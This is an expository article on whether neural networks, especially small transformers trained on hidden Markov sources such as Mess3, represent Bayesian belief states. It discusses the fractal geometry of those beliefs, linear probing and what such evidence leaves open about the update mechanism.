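# Representing beliefs and computing Bayesian updates in neural networks: what the geometry of activations shows and what it leaves open

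## Hidden states, beliefs and the rule that updates them

Many sequences come from a source whose condition nobody observes directly. A patient's daily temperature depends on the course of an infection, and the words of a conversation depend on its subject. To predict the next item, an observer has to estimate the unseen condition from the items so far and revise that estimate after each new one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from evidence, gives the best possible revision. Neural networks that predict sequences, including language models, are trained only to assign high probability to whatever item comes next, not to apply Bayes' rule. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside these networks for the estimates an ideal observer would hold and tried to find out how the networks compute them. Most of this work uses artificial sources small enough that the ideal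 estimates can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### A source with hidden states

The usual description of such a source is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a finite set of hidden states and a finite alphabet of tokens. At each step it emits one token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. One matrix per token records these probabilities. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and ends the step in state $j$. Adding the matrices for all the tokens gives $T$, the matrix of transition probabilities between hidden states, whose rows each sum to one.

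The workhorse of the field is Mess3, a family of HMMs with three hidden states and three tokens, which Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield introduced in 2017. Call the states S0, S1 and S2 and the tokens 0, 1 and 2, so that each state shares a number with the token it favours. Two parameters fix everything else. The source jumps to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and on arriving in a state it emits that state's own token with probability $\alpha$, splitting the remainder equally between the other two tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained networks on many settings of the pair, among them $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. At that setting the matrices are

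$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.42&0.03&0.03\\0.09&0.14&0.03\\0.09&0.03&0.14\end{pmatrix},\quad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.14&0.09&0.03\\0.03&0.42&0.03\\0.03&0.09&0.14\end{pmatrix},\quad T^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.14&0.03&0.09\\0.03&0.14&0.09\\0.03&0.03&0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.42 in the top left corner, for instance, is the probability of staying in S0 (0.7) times the probability of emitting a 0 there (0.6).

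### The belief and its update

Now suppose an observer knows these matrices but sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state, written $\eta$, is a row of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, given everything seen so far. When a token $x$ arrives, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule in matrix form. Each entry of the numerator is the joint probability of seeing $x$ and ending up in a particular state. The denominator adds those entries together, which gives the probability of seeing $x$ at all, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

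Before the first token, the best guess is the long-run share of time the source spends in each state, which is one third each in Mess3. After a 0, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Suppose a second 0 arrives. In Mess3 the update has two steps. The first accounts for the possibility that the source has moved. Each probability $p$ becomes $0.15 + 0.55p$, which is closer to one third, and the belief becomes (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The second step multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing a 0 in that state, which is 0.6 in S0 and 0.2 in the others. The products are (0.288, 0.052, 0.052), and dividing them by their sum, 0.392, gives a new belief of about (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). Had the second token been a 1, the weights would have been 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the products (0.096, 0.156, 0.052), and the new belief about (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

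| Tokens so far | Belief in S0, S1, S2 | Probability that the next token is 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392, 0.304, 0.304 |
| 0 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422, 0.289, 0.289 |
| 0 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329, 0.373, 0.298 |

The belief depends on the order of the tokens, not just their counts. The sequence 1 0 contains the same tokens as 0 1 but leads to a different belief, (0.513, 0.316, 0.171). The observer also never becomes certain of the hidden state. A long run of 0s raises the belief in S0 from 0.6 to 0.735 to 0.788 and on towards 9/11 (about 0.818), where the drift and the evidence cancel out.

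The belief is worth tracking because it can replace the record of past tokens. *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2025), which builds this recursion into a trainable model, describes the belief as a sufficient statistic for the next observation, so once the observer has it, the tokens that led to it add nothing to the prediction. The same holds for every later token, which is a stronger property because two beliefs can agree about the next token and differ about the ones after. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who has just started watching expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. So does an observer who has seen 0 1 and therefore knows that the random bit is next, but only this second observer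 knows that a 0 will follow it.

### How three maps make a fractal

Three probabilities that sum to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state, and the centre is the starting belief. The first token moves the belief from the centre to one of three points, each partway to a corner. There are nine possible points after two tokens and 59,049 after ten. In this setting of Mess3, no two contexts give the same point.

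The pattern they form comes from applying the update rule repeatedly. For a fixed token, the rule maps the triangle into itself. The map for token 0 shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one near the S0 corner, and the maps for 1 and 2 do the same at their own corners. Every belief after the first is the image of an earlier belief under one of these three maps, so the full set consists of three shrunken copies of itself, each of which consists of three smaller copies, and so on. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Why Would Belief States Have a Fractal Structure*, compare this to the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself. That figure can be drawn with a "chaos game", which starts at any point and repeatedly applies one of three shrinking maps, chosen at random, marking each new point. An observer of Mess3 updates beliefs in a similar way, except that the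 incoming token determines which map to apply. The two processes differ slightly because the division in the update rule bends the copies a little and the probability of each token depends on the current belief. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, though, the three copies meet only at their tips, as the Sierpinski copies do.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, surveyed the whole family of settings and found a sizeable region with $x$ below 0.15 where the copies overlap. They also identified two settings where the fractal disappears. With $x = 1/3$, the source's next state doesn't depend on its current one, so the belief depends only on the latest token and can take just three values. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the tokens carry no information about the state, so the belief stays at the centre.

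In *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) use a theorem by Garrett Birkhoff to show that such maps bring any two beliefs closer together, with distance measured by the ratios between probabilities. For the matrices above, their formula gives a factor of at most 0.65 per token. If two observers start with quite different beliefs and read the same ten tokens, at most slightly more than 1 percent of the original distance between their beliefs remains. Recent tokens therefore largely determine the belief, so a finite-window predictor, which looks only at the last few tokens and carries no belief forward, can come very close to the right answer. Anyone who claims to have found Bayesian updating in a network has to consider whether such a predictor could explain the results.

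### Points and arrows

The points of the fractal are the observer's beliefs, but they don't show how the observer moves from one belief to another. Jurgens and Crutchfield, who call a belief state a "mixed state", write in their 2021 paper that the set of mixed states doesn't by itself describe the process. A description also needs the moves between them. Each belief $\eta$ has one arrow for every possible token $x$. The arrow leads to the belief given by the update rule and is labeled with the probability $\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$ that $x$ comes next. From (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), for example, an arrow marked 0 with probability 0.392 leads to (0.735, 0.133, 0.133), and an arrow marked 1 with probability 0.304 leads to (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The points and arrows together form the mixed-state presentation.

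This object is itself an HMM whose states are beliefs, and it generates the same sequences as the original source. The current belief and the next token completely determine the next belief, so the only randomness is in which token comes next. In the original Mess3 process, the next hidden state is still uncertain even when the current hidden state and the next token are known.

To build the presentation, we start from the initial belief, compute its arrows, add any new beliefs they lead to, and repeat this for each new belief until no more appear. For the source that emits 0, 1 and a random bit, the procedure stops at seven beliefs. For Mess3 it never stops, so predicting this three-state source requires infinitely many belief states. David Blackwell found this kind of unbounded growth in 1957.

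The common phrase "belief-state geometry" refers only to the belief vectors, not to the updates between them. For instance, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines belief geometry as the collection of vectors that the possible contexts induce. The word "representing" in a paper's title usually means that this collection is somewhere in the network, and doesn't necessarily imply anything about how one belief is updated to the next.

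### Looking inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In the small networks trained on Mess3, this vector has 64 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back in.

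A layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier positions. If $\vec{v}_s$ is a vector computed from the residual stream at position $s$, then an attention head, the basic unit of this part, adds to position $d$ the weighted sum

$$\sum_{s\le d} A_{d,s}\,\vec{v}_s,$$

in which the weights $A_{d,s}$ are never negative and sum to one. The feed-forward layer (or MLP) then applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the residual stream at each position into probabilities for the next token. Attention is the only place where anything from the past can reach the present position, as Adam Shai stressed in Filan's podcast interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), so whatever the network does about earlier evidence has to pass through that weighted sum.

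To find beliefs in these vectors, researchers use a linear probe. They run many contexts through the network, compute the ideal belief for each, and fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $c$ so that $Wa + c$ is as close as possible to the belief, where $a$ is the vector of activations. A good fit on contexts not used in the fitting shows that the belief can be read from the activations with a simple linear map. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a study of a source with eight hidden states, fitted its probe on 4,000 documents and scored it on 1,000 others. It also probed a control network that had been exposed to the same eight states but had not learned how one state constrains the next. The probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation that the fit explains) was only about 0.08 lower on the control. Much of a probe's success can therefore come from the network recognising the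 current state after enough tokens, even if it has not learned how states follow one another.

A probe also can't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. Activation patching tests this by replacing part of the activations in the middle of a run and observing how the output changes. For example, an experimenter could feed a network the tokens 0 1, overwrite the part of the residual stream that encodes the belief with the value it takes after 0 0, and check whether the predicted probability that the next token is 0 rises from 0.329 to 0.422, the values given in the table above. If it does, the later parts of the network rely on that encoding, but the test doesn't show how the earlier parts produced it.

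### Set, transitions, mechanism

So a claim that a network "does Bayesian updating" may be about the set of belief states (the cloud of points that a probe finds), the transitions (which belief follows which on each token), or the mechanism (the operations on activations and weights by which the network arrives at a belief).

The set is the weakest of these as evidence, since a picture of the points doesn't show the moves between them. When Filan asked whether one could get from the fractal to the dynamics, Riechers answered that the fractal is the beliefs and "not the dynamic among the beliefs". An experimenter who has recorded which context produced which point can recover the moves by pairing each context with the same context plus one token. But even a complete and correct set of moves doesn't determine the mechanism. A network could reach (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) after 0 1 by updating the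 belief it held after the 0, by computing the answer afresh from both tokens without using the earlier belief, or by looking it up in a memorised table of short contexts. The moves from point to point would be identical in all three cases.

Shai and colleagues, who found the Mess3 fractal in a trained transformer, wrote that they had established that the network represents belief states and their geometry, but had not directly tested whether it uses them for Bayesian updating. Their earlier blog post, published in April 2024 under the same title as the paper, says that the belief simplex comes with a rule for where each input moves the belief, and that the experiments had not tested whether the network follows this rule.

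### Why the mechanism is a puzzle

The mechanism would be easy to guess in a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a state forward. The update rule has the same form, since it takes the old belief and returns a new one. A transformer does not carry a state from token to token in this way. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, calls this a deep tension, because belief updating is recurrent while attention works on all positions in parallel.

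Suppose the network has computed the right belief after nine tokens in its last layer. It cannot get the belief after the tenth by applying the update rule once to that result, because the finished belief at position nine is not available to the first layer at position ten. Attention in a given layer reads earlier positions only as they stood on entering that same layer. When a language model generates text, the token it chooses is fed back as input, but the final vector used to choose it is not. Information can pass from position to position only while moving up through the layers, so a network with four layers can pass it at most four times in sequence, however long the context.

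Exact updating is still possible, because the belief after a whole context is the starting belief times a product of matrices, $T^{(x_1)}T^{(x_2)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}$, rescaled once at the end, and the matrices don't have to be multiplied from left to right. One can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, all at the same time, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on up a binary tree. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a transformer construction of this kind, whose required depth grows only with the logarithm of the context's length. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Even with this method, ten tokens take four rounds of pairing, while the transformer that Piotrowski and colleagues analysed has a single layer.

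## Two processes with the same fractal and different transitions

Two sources can have exactly the same belief states but different transitions between them, so finding the fractal in a network is not enough to work out the updates. The pair below is a constructed illustration, not a published experiment, and all its numbers follow from the Mess3 matrices.

### Mess3 with a turn before each step

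Take Mess3 and add one thing. Before each step the source moves one place round a circle, from S0 to S1, from S1 to S2 or from S2 to S0, and only then makes an ordinary Mess3 step. Call this source rotated Mess3. Its matrix for token $x$ is $P\,T^{(x)}$, where

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x = 0.15$, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7, so its output tends to repeat the same symbol (0 0 0 1 1 1). Rotated Mess3 moves to the next state with probability 0.7, so its output tends to cycle through the symbols in order (0 1 2 0 1 2).

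An observer of rotated Mess3 has to make the same turn, which shifts a belief $(a, b, c)$ to $(c, a, b)$, and then apply the Mess3 update. The turn doesn't move the centre of the triangle, so after a first 0 the observers of both sources hold the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). But the most likely next token, with probability 0.392, is another 0 in Mess3 and a 1 in rotated Mess3. If a second 0 arrives, the Mess3 observer moves to (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) and the other observer to about (0.513, 0.316, 0.171).

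Those two points belong to both sources. The table lists all nine beliefs possible after two tokens, with the context that leads to each.

| Belief in S0, S1, S2 | Context in Mess3 | Context in rotated Mess3 | Probability of that context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0 0 | 2 0 | 0.131 |
| 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.513, 0.171, 0.316 | 2 0 | 1 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0 1 | 2 1 | 0.101 |
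| 0.133, 0.735, 0.133 | 1 1 | 0 1 | 0.131 |
| 0.171, 0.513, 0.316 | 2 1 | 1 1 | 0.101 |
| 0.316, 0.171, 0.513 | 0 2 | 2 2 | 0.101 |
| 0.171, 0.316, 0.513 | 1 2 | 0 2 | 0.101 |
| 0.133, 0.133, 0.735 | 2 2 | 1 2 | 0.131 |

The match holds at every context length because Mess3 has a symmetry. Renaming the states and tokens together, 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, leaves the process unchanged. In matrix form, $P^{-1}T^{(x)}P = T^{(x+1)}$, with $x+1$ taken modulo 3. So if a context leads to the belief $\eta$, the context with every token advanced by one has the same probability and leads to $\eta P$. Let $B_n$ be the list of beliefs Mess3 can reach after $n$ tokens, each with its probability. Multiplying every belief in $B_n$ by $P$ therefore gives $B_n$ again.

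The rest follows by induction on $n$. Before any token, both observers are at the centre. Suppose both sources have the list $B_n$ after $n$ tokens. The observer of rotated Mess3 first rotates each belief, which leaves the list unchanged, and then applies the Mess3 update with the Mess3 token probabilities. This gives $B_{n+1}$, the same list the Mess3 observer gets. Both sources therefore reach the same points equally often at every length, so they produce the same fractal.

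Renaming the tokens can't turn one source into the other, because it doesn't change the probability that a token repeats the one before it, which is 0.392 in Mess3 and 0.304 in rotated Mess3. The sources also lead to different beliefs after a long run of 0s: the probability that an observer of Mess3 assigns to S0 approaches 0.818, while the beliefs of an observer of rotated Mess3 settle near (0.514, 0.284, 0.201).

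Colouring the points by prediction would tell the two sources apart if they attached different predictions to the same point, but whether they do depends on when the observer records the belief. If the observer of rotated Mess3 records it just after the turn, the matrices become $T^{(x)}P$. The probabilities of all token sequences stay the same, and so does the set of points, because the turn maps it onto itself. The next-token predictions of the two sources now agree at every point. For example, the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives probability 0.392 to a 0 in both. The sources differ only in how a token updates the belief. From (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a 0 leads to (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) in Mess3 and to (0.133, 0.735, 0.133) in rotated Mess3, so the probability that the next two tokens are both 0 is 0.165 in Mess3 and 0.113 in rotated Mess3.

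The lowest achievable prediction loss doesn't distinguish the two processes either. Both visit the same beliefs equally often, and at each belief their next-symbol distributions have the same entropy, so a perfect predictor has the same average loss on both.

### Maps that share an attractor

This ambiguity is familiar in the mathematics of fractals. An iterated function system (IFS) is a finite set of maps, each of which brings points closer together. John Hutchinson proved that exactly one non-empty, closed and bounded set, called the attractor, equals the union of its own images under the maps. Jurgens and Crutchfield show that a mixed-state presentation is a "place-dependent" IFS, meaning that the probability of choosing each map depends on the current point. In their 2021 paper, they add that an ergodic HMM, one whose long-run statistics don't depend on where it starts, has a single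 attractor and a single long-run distribution over it. So the maps determine the fractal, including how often the observer visits each part.

The reverse fails whenever the attractor has a symmetry. Let $A$ be the attractor of maps $f_0, f_1, f_2$, and let $\sigma$ be a symmetry, so that $\sigma(A) = A$. Replace each map by "first $\sigma$, then $f_i$". The union of the new images is

$$\bigcup_i f_i(\sigma(A)) = \bigcup_i f_i(A) = A,$$

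and since a system has only one attractor, the new maps generate $A$ as well. Rotated Mess3 is this construction with $\sigma$ as a turn of the triangle. The Mess3 fractal is also symmetric under swapping two corners, so any of the five permutations that actually move something can take the place of $P$. That makes six different sources with one fractal between them.

A smaller example is the Cantor set, which remains after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. The maps $x/3$ and $(x+2)/3$ generate it. Because the set is symmetric about its midpoint, the flipped maps $(1-x)/3$ and $1-x/3$ generate it too, even though $x/3$ keeps the point 0 at 0 and its flipped version sends 0 to 1/3. *Self-similar subsets of the Cantor set* (2014) proves that in any system of linear maps that generates this set, each map must shrink by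 a power of 3, with or without a flip.

For one class of systems on the line, symmetry is the only way this can happen. Suppose two systems share an attractor, and every map shrinks by the factor $r$ in one system, while every map shrinks by $r$ and also flips in the other. Zhang (2026) proved in *A positive answer to a symmetry conjecture on homogeneous IFS* that the attractor must then be symmetric, provided that the copies within it overlap at most negligibly. De-Jun Feng and Yang Wang had left this question open in 2009.

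How often the system visits each point can also narrow down the possible maps. *On the minimal generating weighted IFS of self-similar measure* (Zhang, 2026) considers two maps on the line that shrink by the same factor and have fixed but unequal probabilities. Their long-run distribution nearly identifies them, because any other system with a common shrinking factor that produces the same distribution consists of the original maps applied several steps at a time. Equal probabilities are the exception because they make the distribution symmetric, so flipping the maps doesn't change it. Mess3 is like this exception because its observer visits the three corners equally often.

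Even in the favourable cases, a picture doesn't show what counts as one step. Reading Mess3 two tokens at a time gives nine maps and the same fractal. Zhang also describes a four-map system for the Cantor set that sometimes takes one step of the original system and sometimes two, yet produces the same distribution. In general, finding every system that generates a given set is a research problem. In *Generating Iterated Function Systems for the Vicsek Snowflake and the Koch Curve*, Yao and Li solved it for those two fractals and some related sets.

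These theorems concern maps that shrink all distances by a fixed factor. They don't apply directly to belief updates, which distort the triangle slightly and occur with probabilities that depend on the current belief. But they suggest that a source without symmetry may allow far fewer alternative transitions than Mess3, the field's most common test case, which is highly symmetric.

### Working backwards from a picture

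A reader of the blog post by Shai and colleagues asked whether one could someday inspect a network, find something that looks like a mixed-state picture, and infer the HMM from it. Computer graphics has a similar question, called the fractal inverse problem. *Learning Image Fractals Using Chaotic Differentiable Point Splatting* (2025) defines it as finding an IFS whose attractor matches a given image. The main tool is Michael Barnsley's collage theorem. One applies the candidate maps to the target image and takes the union of the results, called the collage. If the collage is close to the target, the attractor will be too. This is a good test of resemblance, but it can't separate Mess3 from rotated Mess3, because their maps produce identical collages.

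Finding even one suitable system is hard. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) reports that one recent method needs about an hour of optimisation per image, in part because the search gets stuck in poor local solutions. The paper's own network is trained to output an unordered set of maps directly. The missing order matters for studying belief updates, because a picture doesn't show which map belongs to which token.

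The belief picture can also suggest structure that prediction doesn't need. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a two-state HMM whose belief states form a Cantor set. The two possible tokens are equally likely at every one of those beliefs, so the output is a sequence of fair coin flips. An observer who wants to know the hidden state has infinitely many beliefs to track, but predicting the next tokens requires tracking nothing, so a network trained on them would have no reason to represent the Cantor set. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe such cases as rare and easy to check for. Still, the example shows that the ideal observer's geometry depends on the HMM chosen to describe the data, and many HMMs can generate the same sequences.

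### What labelled points add

Experimenters usually know which context produced each activation, so they can recover the transitions between beliefs by pairing contexts with their continuations. If the context 0 leads to the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and 0 0 leads to (0.735, 0.133, 0.133), the source can't be rotated Mess3.

A few labelled points are enough to determine how each token updates beliefs. The update for one token multiplies the belief by a 3-by-3 matrix and rescales the result, so the matrix has eight unknowns apart from its overall scale. Each before-and-after pair of beliefs supplies two equations, so four pairs determine the matrix up to scale, as long as no three of the starting beliefs lie on a line. The centre and the three beliefs after one token meet that condition. For Mess3, the rows of $T$ must sum to one, which fixes the three remaining scales. The thirteen beliefs for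 contexts of up to two tokens, if labelled and noiseless, therefore determine all three matrices exactly. Without labels, the same thirteen points fit six different sources.

Linear probing already uses these labels, since it fits each activation to the belief for its own context. As a control, Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which context went with which point, and the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. A successful probe is therefore evidence for more than the set of points, although the resulting plot doesn't show which context each point belongs to. Building a transition table from the labelled activations of a real, imperfect network raises further problems, discussed later.

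### Recovering the updates from token statistics

One can also get the updates without looking inside any network. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2008), start from how often single tokens, pairs and triples occur. For Mess3, which has as many tokens as states, the idea fits in a few lines. Let $G_{ij}$ be the probability that the first two tokens are $i$ and $j$, and let $H^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the first three are $i$, $x$ and $j$. Let $M$ be the matrix of chances that each state emits each token next, which is 0.48 for the state's own token and 0.26 for the others. Finally, let row $i$ of $L$ be $\pi T^{(i)}$, where $\pi$ is the starting belief. Then $G = LM$ and $H^{(x)} = L\,T^{(x)}M$, so

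$$G^{-1}H^{(x)} = M^{-1}T^{(x)}M.$$

The left-hand side can be computed by counting tokens. The right-hand side is the update matrix in coordinates where the vector being updated is the next-token probabilities $\eta M$ instead of the belief $\eta$. For instance, multiplying (0.392, 0.304, 0.304) by the matrix for token 0 and rescaling gives (0.422, 0.289, 0.289), the prediction after 0 0. For rotated Mess3, the same calculation gives $M^{-1}T^{(x)}PM$, so token statistics distinguish the two sources even though their fractals are the same.

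When a source has more tokens than states, the algorithm first compresses the table of pairs with a singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that matter in a matrix. The algorithm requires the transition matrix and the emission probabilities to have full rank, which roughly means that no state is redundant. In the Mess3 family, this condition fails at exactly the two settings where the fractal disappears, $x = 1/3$ and $\alpha = 1/3$.

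The unknown change of coordinates limits the method, because token counts determine $M^{-1}T^{(x)}M$ but not $M$ itself. Johnson (2012), in *A Simple Explanation of A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, notes that the method can't be used to answer questions about the hidden states because it never deals with them explicitly. It does avoid the local optima that affect methods based on maximising likelihood. Hsu and his co-authors offer an extra step that estimates the original transition and emission matrices, but they call it generally unstable, according to *Implementing spectral methods for hidden Markov models with real-valued emissions* (2014).

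The more important limit for studying networks is that all this describes the data. Someone with a long enough sample could recover the update matrices without training a network. Labelled activations are more informative because they show whether the network's own representations follow the right transitions, but they don't show how the network computes each point from the tokens.

A predictor could compute the beliefs for Rotated Mess3 in two different ways. A recurrent predictor could turn its belief at every step and then apply the Mess3 update. A predictor that knows each token's position could instead subtract that position from the token, modulo 3, apply ordinary Mess3 inference to the recoded tokens, and then turn the result by the length of the context. After 0 0, for example, the recoded tokens are 2 1. Mess3 inference gives (0.171, 0.513, 0.316), and two turns bring it to (0.513,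 0.316, 0.171), the same belief as before. The two methods give the same belief for every context, and therefore the same transitions between beliefs. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to intervene on the computation, perhaps by changing the position signal on the last token alone. This would change the output of the predictor that uses positions but not the output of the recurrent one.

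### Structure in the data and structure in the model

The difficulty extends well beyond fractals. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that studying one layer's activations in isolation tends to find features that explain the activations' statistics, but the model's own computations may not use those features. They imagine a network that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, although in the data the pairs always fall on a complicated curve. The curve will be plain to see in the activations even though the network doesn't use it in its computations.

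The same mistake is possible with belief states. Suppose a network only copied its latest token into the residual stream. A linear probe on that copy would explain 82 percent of the variance among the nine beliefs in the table above, weighted by probability. The figure is the same for rotated Mess3, because the latest token determines the same corner of the fractal in both sources. Much of a good fit can therefore come from the input alone. The evidence about transitions is in the position within each corner, which depends on earlier tokens.

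Chughtai and Bushnaq also describe the opposite problem, where a computation leaves by-products. A layer that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons produces ten-dimensional activations, but the rest of the network uses only one direction in that space. That direction can't be identified from the layer's activations alone, because it depends on the weights that read from the layer. They therefore propose using activations or gradients from several layers together, or decomposing the weights directly.

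Several commenters objected to the post, arguing that interventions such as activation patching can distinguish real features from spurious ones. The authors replied that such interventions give some signal about whether a feature has causal effects, but that it would be hard to tell the model's true feature from another direction that closely resembles it. Another commenter thought the examples were sound but didn't justify the title, since a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction and are a good place to start. The authors agreed that theirs was "not a knockdown argument". A different objection was that studying weights also leaves something out, because nobody can judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing from the data what A and B are.

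Looking at more layers doesn't fully solve the problem either. One commenter pointed out that if a layer only rotates the two-dimensional space containing the curve, a method that compares activations before and after that layer will find the curve in both. The authors agreed and said that current multi-layer methods are a step in the right direction but have similar problems.

Unused structure is less of a concern for Mess3 than for the curve. Because $M$ is invertible, different beliefs always give different next-token probabilities, so a network that predicts accurately must use its position in the fractal. Activation patching can confirm this. The transitions between beliefs are harder to test this way, because later positions never read a transformer's final-layer vectors. Overwriting the belief there would not change the next belief, even in a network whose beliefs follow the correct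 transitions on every context.

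## The fractal found in a transformer's activations

Shai and colleagues started this line of research by training a very small transformer, with four layers, one attention head per layer and a ten-token context window, on sequences from Mess3. They set $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, so the source changes state less often than in the examples so far and each token is stronger evidence about the state. After a single 0, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Earlier tokens still matter a good deal. If a 0 arrives after a long run of 1s, the belief is about (0.395, 0.570, 0.035), which still favours S1. They trained the network only to predict the next token and gave it no information about hidden states or beliefs.

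To look for beliefs, the researchers ran all 88,572 possible contexts of one to ten tokens through the trained network. They then used linear regression to fit a probe to the residual stream after the last layer. The probe maps each context to a point in the triangle, and together the points closely matched the true fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A probe given only the latest token would have an error about fifty times as large, judging by the nine beliefs possible after two tokens.

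### Checking that the fractal was learned

A map from 64 dimensions to a triangle can be adjusted to some extent to produce a desired shape, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They repeated the regression at different points in training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, and that the error of the fit fell along with the network's prediction loss. They also fitted the map on a random 20 percent of the contexts and tested it on the other 80 percent. Over a thousand repetitions, the error stayed about the same. When they fitted the map to the shuffled labels described earlier, it produced only the centre of the triangle. The centre is the average belief, which is the best guess when an activation carries no information about its label.

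These controls make it very unlikely that the fractal is an artifact of the regression. However, the 20/80 split held out contexts only from the probe, not from the network. The network trained for a million rounds on batches of 64 fresh sequences, an average of at least a thousand sequences for every possible string of ten tokens. Common strings came up far more often than rare ones, but the training data still included most of the contexts used to test the probe. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network can compute the right belief for a context that was absent from its training data.

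Mess3 is also a weak test because, as a reader of the original blog post pointed out, finding a Mess3 belief amounts to finding the next-token prediction, which the network has to encode in the last layer anyway. The network's final linear map gives the logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a shared constant, rather than the probabilities themselves, so a network that stored only its prediction would show a slightly bent fractal. But for the nine beliefs possible after two tokens, a linear map from those logarithms to the beliefs explains about 99 percent of the variance. Any accurate predictor of Mess3 would therefore give close to a good fit in its last layer.

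### Different beliefs with the same prediction

The paper's second source, Random-random-XOR, separates beliefs from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they were equal and 1 if they differed, and repeats. Any two bits in its output are statistically independent, so a network has to combine three or more to learn anything useful.

If an observer knows that a new block has just begun, a first bit of 0 means the next two bits must be 00 or 11, and a first bit of 1 means they must be 01 or 10. In both cases the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two beliefs give the same next-token prediction even though they have no two-bit continuation in common. An observer who starts in the middle of a sequence also has to work out where the blocks begin. There are 36 belief states in all, each a distribution over five hidden states, and many of them share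 a next-token prediction.

Shai and colleagues could not find this geometry in any single layer, including the last. It appeared only when they fitted the probe to the activations of all the layers, joined into one vector. They then compared distances between pairs of represented beliefs with distances between the true beliefs, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.95, and with distances between next-token predictions, which gave only 0.31. The fitting accounts for part of the 0.95, since the regression was trained to output those beliefs. But if the network had kept only its next-token prediction, beliefs with the same prediction would have had the same activations, and no linear map could have separated them.

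The larger probe has more room to overfit because it takes at least 256 numbers per context as input, and by direct count there are only 1,046 possible contexts of up to ten bits. The paper describes the shuffling and the 20/80 split for Mess3, where the probe uses 64 numbers and there are far more contexts.

The last layer was expected to lose some of this information, because only the next-token prediction is needed there. The finding that no single layer contained the whole geometry is more interesting for the question of updating. Attention reads earlier positions only at its own layer, so if no layer ever holds the complete belief, attention can't collect the old belief from the previous position and apply the update rule to it. A single layer could still hold the complete belief in a form that a linear probe misses. Taken at face value, though, the result counts against the simplest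 picture of updating, in which the network moves a finished belief forward one token at a time.

### Good prediction doesn't require this geometry

A recurrent network has to keep everything from the past that could matter later, because it can't reread the tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield to this effect, but say its implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can reread the earlier tokens at every step, so it could in principle discard whatever the current prediction doesn't need.

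A transformer can predict accurately without representing beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand for a hackathon in June 2024. According to Shai and colleagues, his network solves random-random-XOR perfectly but does not represent the belief geometry linearly. The linear geometry in their trained network therefore reflects what training tends to find, since accurate prediction doesn't guarantee it. A failed linear probe also doesn't show that a network predicts badly or ignores the hidden state.

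### What the regression takes from the experimenter

In the discussion of limitations cited earlier, the authors call the representations "quite suggestive" of some form of Bayesian updating, but add that they don't know whether the network has anything like a circuit for it. The abstract is worded less carefully. It describes the structure inside the network as "the meta-dynamics of belief updating", which is easy to read as a claim that the network performs the updates.

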